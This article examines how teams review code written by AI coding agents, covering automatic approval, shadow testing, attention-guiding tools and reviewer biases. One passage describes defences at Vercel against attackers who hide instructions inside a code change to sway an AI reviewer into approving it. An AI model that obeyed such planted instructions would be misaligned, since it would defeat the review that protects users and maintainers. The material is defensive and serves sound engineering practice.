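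Many of StrongDM's products contain AI agents that behave differently each time, so the team doesn't expect every run to succeed. It measures "satisfaction", the share of all runs through all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. A language model often judges this.

A high average can hide a serious fault. Suppose the team has 50 scenarios and runs each one 20 times. If one scenario fails on every run and the others never fail, satisfaction is 98%, although one group of users can't do what they need. Reporting the worst scenario as well as the average would expose this. A mistake that the agents and the judge share is harder to detect. If an agent misunderstands how Slack handles a deleted account, and agents also wrote the imitation of Slack, the code could match the imitation and both could be wrong.

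Willison (2026), a programmer who saw the team's work before its public announcement, asks how it can be sensible to leave code unread when models are known to make mistakes. McCarthy would presumably reply that the scenarios catch the mistakes that matter, but the post reports no defect or incident rates. Under the decision rule, if a defect could cost $100,000, a $60 review that catches 60% of defects pays for itself unless fewer than one change in 1,000 is defective. To justify skipping review by showing with 90% confidence that the rate is that low, a team would have to examine about 2,300 changes thoroughly and find no defects.

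Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the approach reverses how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't prepared for it. Intercom says that in its own system, whoever ships a change remains accountable for it, watches it go live and rolls it back if necessary. This works when that person understands the change, but it is less clear what accountability means for someone who has read neither the code nor a useful explanation of it.

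Most teams also have existing code that people still edit. Cate compares these teams to self-driving cars that share the road with human drivers, and considers their situation harder than building from scratch. Teams can lose their understanding of such a codebase even if they don't adopt StrongDM's rules. The Claude Code team still assigns people to risky changes, yet it has said that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

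### Introducing automatic approval

Before letting any change merge unread, a team can test its rule in shadow mode, where the system records what it would have approved while people still review every change. Vercel ran its classifier this way and spent about three weeks revising the instructions before the labels were accurate enough. It then showed the labels to engineers, who could mark them as wrong, before letting low-risk changes merge without review. Prime Video also planned to test its risk model in shadow mode during live events.

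The most informative cases in shadow running are changes the system would have approved but people sent back, reverted or later had to fix. Reviewers miss defects too, so the team should use reverts and incidents as well as reviewers' decisions. It should also check each category of change separately.

It helps to leave the final decision to fixed rules that a person can read. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes how AI reviewers at the backup company report problems with a severity and a confidence, and a separate program applies fixed rules to decide whether a change may merge. Vercel's model can return only "low" or "high", so an attacker who hides instructions in a change can at worst get that change approved. Vercel also removes invisible characters from the text the model reads and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors.

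Vercel decided in advance what would end its trial. One condition was an overall revert rate above 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%. Low-risk changes start with far fewer reverts, so they could become much worse before the overall rate reached 5.1%. Vercel also had a 1% limit for low-risk changes that skipped review, which would reveal a problem in that group sooner.

A team that lets changes merge without human review should still have a person review a random sample of them. The sample should be random because changes that authors pick for review will differ from the rest. If the person reads the sampled changes before they merge, the sample also serves as the comparison group that RADAR's evaluation lacks. A repository like Vercel's, with about 230 unread changes a week, would produce about 23 audits a week at a sampling rate of 10%. After ten weeks without finding a defect, the team could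 conclude with 90% confidence that its audits would find defects in fewer than 1% of changes. If auditors catch only 60% of defects, the true rate could be as high as 1.7%.

Fast rollback limits the harm a defect can do, so a team can merge more changes unread. The Claude Code team puts new features behind flags, which let it turn a feature off without another release. Colleagues use each feature first, and then the team releases it to users gradually. A team should practise reverting changes before relying on rollback. Rollback can't recover leaked customer data or undo a completed payment, so a person should still read changes that could cause such harm.

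A new model can invalidate the measurements behind these decisions. A stronger coding agent may make fewer mistakes but leave ones that the checks rarely catch, and a new reviewing model may miss different faults or be more lenient. Stark explains that Ona, a development-tools company, treats replacing the AI model as a material change to its written approval policy. Ona's head of product design and engineering must approve changes to the reviewer's instructions.

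According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case for its AI reviewer and adopts a new model or prompt only if it scores better. The test set should also include harmless changes, as it should when a team first chooses a reviewer. If the coding agent and the reviewer now come from the same company, a team should remeasure how often the reviewer catches what the other checks miss.

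If a team sets a percentile threshold, such as the safest half of changes, and keeps recalculating the cutoff, half will always qualify, even after a new agent has made all of them riskier. A threshold based on predicted incident rate would admit fewer changes in that case, provided that the team has checked the predictions against recent outcomes. Until it has, it can return to shadow running for the changes that the new agent writes or reviews.

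## Directing the human reviewer's attention

A reviewer who receives a change still has to decide what to read first and how closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents write. Reviewers who skim parts of a change should choose those parts deliberately.

### What to read first

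Suppose an agent's change lets customers download all their invoices as one file. It edits 14 files and has passed every check. A reviewer who starts at the top of the first file may spend twenty minutes on formatting code before discovering that customers had asked for something else. It makes more sense to start with whatever could make the rest not worth reading, and with whatever the automated checks took for granted:

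| Read in this order | Question | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| The original request | Does the change solve the right problem? | Customers wanted a monthly statement, not every invoice |
| Specification and tests | Are the expected results right, and has anyone weakened a test? | A test expects cancelled invoices to count towards the total |
| Interfaces and stored data | What else depends on the parts that changed? | The accounting system reads a database column that the change renames |
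| Security boundaries | Who can reach this code, and what can they see? | Any customer can download another customer's invoices |
| Lines that a tool has flagged | Is this particular choice right? | The code uses `>=` where the request calls for `>` |

The tests come early because a wrong expected result is often easier to spot than a mistake in the code being tested. If a test for the digit-shifting function expects shifting 12 by 2 to give 21, a reviewer who has just read the request can catch the mistake without opening the function. Data changes come before ordinary code because they are hard to undo once the new version has been running.

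Security needs a human reader partly because AI reviewers may neglect it. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik et al., 2026) reports that 19.1% of human review comments at Meta concerned security, compared with 2.0% of comments from the company's AI reviewer. The human sample included only comments that led to a code change, so the true gap may be smaller.

No experiment seems to have compared this order with another, but it resembles what many reviewers already do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 63% of developers compared an agent's work with the requirements, while 56% inspected the edited lines. Meta's review tool ARCTIC, which Maddila and colleagues built, also starts with the purpose of a change. It infers the purpose from the developer's conversation with the agent, has a model describe what the code does, and scores the difference, or "drift", from 0 to 100.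 It then lists the parts of the code that most need reading.

Between versions, authors who saw the drift score reduced drift by about 6 points more than authors who didn't. They had chosen to use the new interface, so they may already have been more careful. The score also depends on the purpose ARCTIC infers. If the conversation contains the agent's misreading of "exceeds", ARCTIC could treat that misreading as the goal and report no drift. A reviewer should therefore read the original request as well as any summary of it.

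### Highlighting uncertain code

Gros and Devanbu hope that scores for tokens and lines will guide programmers to the code most likely to need changes. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested how programmers respond to such guidance and whether it helps them. The 30 participants worked at a large US technology company, and 16 had never used an AI code-completion tool.

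Each participant had up to ten minutes for each of three short Python exercises. Each came with a faulty solution by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, for the participant to correct. One solution had no highlights. In another, the researchers highlighted tokens to which Codex had given a probability below about 0.69. In the third, they highlighted tokens that programmers were likely to edit. The researchers randomised the order of the exercises and which exercise had which highlights.

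To find the likely edits, the researchers had first asked nine other programmers to correct the same solutions, with six working on each. The researchers then highlighted any token that at least four of the six had changed. Across the three exercises, the two methods marked almost the same amount of text, 203 characters for likely edits and 205 for low-probability tokens.

| Result | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
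|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per exercise | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Participants who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Participants were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted. The speed advantage of highlighting likely edits over no highlights was borderline significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting low-probability tokens brought no clear benefit on any measure.

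The low-probability highlights failed because a low probability often meant only that several choices would have worked, as with the variable name `cut` in the earlier example. One exercise was to write a number in base 7, and Codex's solution added an unwanted zero to every answer. The likely-edit method highlighted only that zero, while the low-probability method highlighted correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`. In another exercise, Codex used the keyword `end`, which doesn't exist in Python, but gave it too high a probability for the low-probability method to highlight it.

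Participants often changed tokens on the likely-edit list even without highlighting, but they changed more of them when they were highlighted. They changed 47% of these tokens when nothing was highlighted and 65% when the tokens were highlighted. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 23% and 26%.

The likely-edit highlights were a best case, because a team can't have nine people correct every change before the reviewer sees it. A practical tool would have to learn from edits to other code, and it would learn little about mistakes that programmers usually overlook. Highlights also can't mark missing code. In the base 7 exercise, deleting the extra zero made the code pass every test but left one edge case wrong. Three of the nine participants who saw likely edits stopped there, as did three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven with none. These numbers are too small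 to show whether highlights encouraged people to stop early.

### Highlighting decisions and risky regions

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with changes written by current coding agents. The closest follow-up also concerns code completion. In *HiLDe*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that uses a second model to check whether any of the first model's alternatives for each token would significantly change what the program does. It highlights only the decisions where one would. When a programmer selects a highlighted decision, such as which function to use for protecting a stored password, the assistant shows the alternatives and explains how they differ.

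In a test, 18 participants, mostly students, wrote code with significantly fewer vulnerabilities using HiLDe than using an ordinary assistant. The model was likely to write insecure code for the chosen tasks, so participants had many opportunities to catch vulnerabilities. HiLDe's explanations and alternatives may also have helped more than its highlights. Some of Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants had complained that highlights showed them where to look but not what might be wrong.

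ARCTIC uses a language model to highlight regions of a finished code change that deserve a reviewer's attention, and a second pass discards weak suggestions. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. For 9.8% of these changes, at least one of the tool's top five findings was in the same place as the problem, compared with 3.0% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. Someone who read only the highlighted regions would therefore usually miss the known problem.

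Meta has nonetheless let some authors merge changes without a colleague reviewing them first when drift is low and the tool highlights nothing. Maddila and colleagues report no defects attributed to these changes, but 0.33% of the changes were reverted, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Only 78 authors a week were completing these self-reviews by late spring 2026, so a handful of reverts may account for the difference. The higher revert rate is still a reason not to treat the absence of highlights as approval.

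Other information might help reviewers more than highlights. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) outlines an experiment in which developers would review agents' changes by looking at either the edited lines alone or those lines plus the prompt, a short rationale or the full record of the agent's session. It would measure defects found, false alarms and time. In October 2026 it was still being planned.

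### What reviewers asked for

For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, researchers at Lund University and the programming-tool company JetBrains (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) asked practitioners what would help them review an agent's edits to several files. They began with a workshop where 17 people listed 64 difficulties, grouped them and voted on which groups were dangerous. Trust received 12 of the 17 "dangerous" votes. The agent presents every line with the same apparent confidence, so reviewers can't tell which parts need care.

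The researchers call the central problem "trust calibration", meaning the ability to give each part of a change as much attention as its risk deserves. They reached this conclusion partly because they set aside broken code and misunderstood intent, which came up more often than trust, as problems to solve while the agent is writing.

Seven of the participants returned to sketch a tool, which the researchers turned into a prototype with three levels:

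| Level | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Overview | Diagrams of the change and a guided explanation of the agent's choices |
| File | Risk ratings for files and lines, and an AI judge's verdicts as traffic lights |
| Code snippet | The change divided into the smallest pieces that can be applied without breaking the build or the tests |

The participants proposed rating a line as risky if programmers had rarely changed it before. That could protect old code that much else depends on, but it wouldn't help with the digit-shifting function if the whole function were new. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues acknowledge that the AI judge could make the same mistakes as the agent. They suggest using it to direct attention, with a clear warning that its verdicts are uncertain.

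The researchers showed an animation of the prototype to software professionals and surveyed them. They received 97 responses but discarded 54 that appeared to come from language models. The remaining 43 respondents gave the three levels average ratings between 3.5 and 3.9 out of 5, with the snippet level highest. 72% said they would use such a tool, and 63% expected it to reduce reviewing effort. Respondents were least convinced by a "security cage", which would show reviewers the limits on what the agent could do, because many thought those limits belonged in the agent's settings.

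None of these respondents used the prototype to review a real change, and the study didn't measure whether the prototype helps people find defects. About a third of the respondents had also taken part in the earlier workshops. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), published in October, presents the same study for a wider audience, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Moving work to the author

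Reviewers can give more attention to less obvious problems if the code's author fixes the obvious ones first. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 Microsoft developers and analysed 2,590 responses to a survey from July and August 2026. Among those who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews, while 22% found it easier. Most respondents (71%) said their reviews now focused more on higher-level matters such as design and intent.

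Of the respondents, 82% had used AI review themselves, and they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't. This correlation doesn't show that AI review is useless or adds to the load, because reviewers with the longest queues have the most reason to try it and might be further behind without it. One interviewee had built a review agent because code review could have filled eight hours a day. To measure the effect, a company would have to give the tools to a random group of reviewers and compare their workload with everyone else's.

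Among survey respondents who used AI for review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Faster reviewers can still fall behind if the number of changes grows more quickly than their reviewing speed.

When Newman and colleagues asked which other measures had helped, respondents favoured ones that give authors more to do before a colleague gets involved:

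| Measure | Had used it or seen it used | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own changes before submitting them | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent and the decisions they made | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages and rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready, for example with a passing build | 41% | 15% |
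| Tools block changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |

Respondents ranked reading selectively within a change about equal to setting aside more time for review as ways to manage their own attention. These rankings are opinions rather than measurements of what helped, and only about 9% of the people invited took part. But the preference for explanations fits the finding that developers more often met authors who couldn't explain their own changes than they had before AI.

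The code's author can do the first review with an AI tool, preferably in a new conversation, since models are more lenient with code they have just written. One interviewee, an engineering manager, asks everyone to run the team's review agent before submitting, then runs it again to check that they did. Authors should also check the agent's findings before passing them on, because unchecked findings give the reviewer more to read.

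### How large a change should be

A common rule limits changes to 200 or 400 lines. It goes back to a 2006 study in which SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, looked at about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers reported fewer defects per thousand lines when changes were larger. But we can't tell from reported defects how many the reviewers missed, and large changes may contain more routine code with fewer defects to find. The limit is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is based on one company's human-written code, and the study didn't establish the size at which people stop noticing defects.

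Two more recent surveys suggest that large changes are hard to review. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents said that changes were too large at least half the time, and many more thought the problem had grown since AI arrived than thought it had shrunk. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 55% of respondents found large or multi-file changes by agents difficult to review. Neither survey measured how many defects reviewers missed.

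The median change at the company He and colleagues studied was 61 lines, so a line limit would affect only some changes. Splitting a 1,200-line change into four submissions also doesn't reduce the amount to read. Splitting helps if each part makes sense alone, but if a function is in one part and its only caller is in another, the reviewer may miss a mismatch between them. The prototype's snippet level avoids this by grouping edits that depend on one another.

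### Looking only where the tool points

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check less for oneself. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) studied its effect on code review in an experiment with 29 developers, who carried out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in these programs. The developers reviewed some programs without help and others starting from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, the researchers prepared a review that listed every planted problem and told the developers it was automatic.

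Developers who started with GPT-4's review kept 89% of the problems it listed. Developers given either kind of automated review concentrated on the places it mentioned, while those working without help commented much more widely across the code. GPT-4's review led to more low-severity findings but no more high-severity ones. Even the complete list saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

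GPT-4 is far behind current models, and a better AI reviewer would flag more of the serious problems. But if people look mainly at what it flags, they will miss most of what it misses. One practitioner in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) warned that reviewers may assume the bot would have reported any other problem. Newman and colleagues found that 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that relying on AI had left their own review insufficient.

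Missing highlights can reassure people in the same way. A participant in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study said of unmarked code, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". A green badge is even less informative, because it doesn't show which faults the tool checked for. A label such as "no type errors; permissions not checked" would be harder to misunderstand.

Reviewers can limit the AI's influence on their judgment by reading the request, tests and security boundaries before they open its comments. A team could also ask reviewers to read one randomly chosen section that the tool left unmarked. If these sections often contain defects, the tool is missing too many.

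### Habits and assumptions about the author

Reviewers may also become less careful with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes to open-source projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the first and second halves of each person's reviews. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

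Better code from the agents could also explain this pattern, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly. Awan's comparison also found that reviews became less detailed in repositories where no agents were active. Habituation is plausible but unproven. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, which takes little extra effort if several people know the code. Comparing each reviewer's approvals with later defects would show whether trust had grown faster than quality.

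What reviewers believe about the author of code can also affect their judgement. In an experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found that the author's seniority biased reviews, but disclosing AI use did not. A label can still change what reviewers look for, even if it doesn't change their overall rating. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, 12 participants (37.5%) applied different criteria to code labelled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect fewer logic errors and paid more attention to readability and conventions. They would be less likely to catch the fault in the digit-shifting function, because its code is easy to read.

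### Believing you understand the code

Reading the right lines doesn't help if the reviewer misunderstands them. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) points out that programmers who write a change themselves have to understand the existing code, or the change usually won't work. When an agent makes the change and it passes CI, nothing tests whether the reviewer understands it.

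People tend to believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". The original experiments used devices such as sewing machines and can openers. Spinellis argues that the same could happen with algorithms and software designs, and that language models make it worse by writing code that looks right even when it is wrong. This argument draws on research in other fields rather than measurements of code review. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 51% of developers said that problems in plausible-looking code were hard to spot.

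Reviewers also seem to ask fewer questions about agents' code. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviewers were trying to understand the change in 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% of their comments on agent-written code. They may have less to ask, or they may see little point in asking when the author can't explain the change. Either way, they have fewer chances to discover that they have misunderstood something.

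Reviewers can test their understanding of code more reliably by predicting its output than by judging how confident they feel. Before running the digit-shifting function, a reviewer can use the request to write down the expected answers for shifts just below, at and just above the comparison's threshold. For the number 12, shifts of 1, 2 and 3 should give 21, 12 and 21. The function returns 21 all three times, so the reviewer has either misread the request or found the bug.
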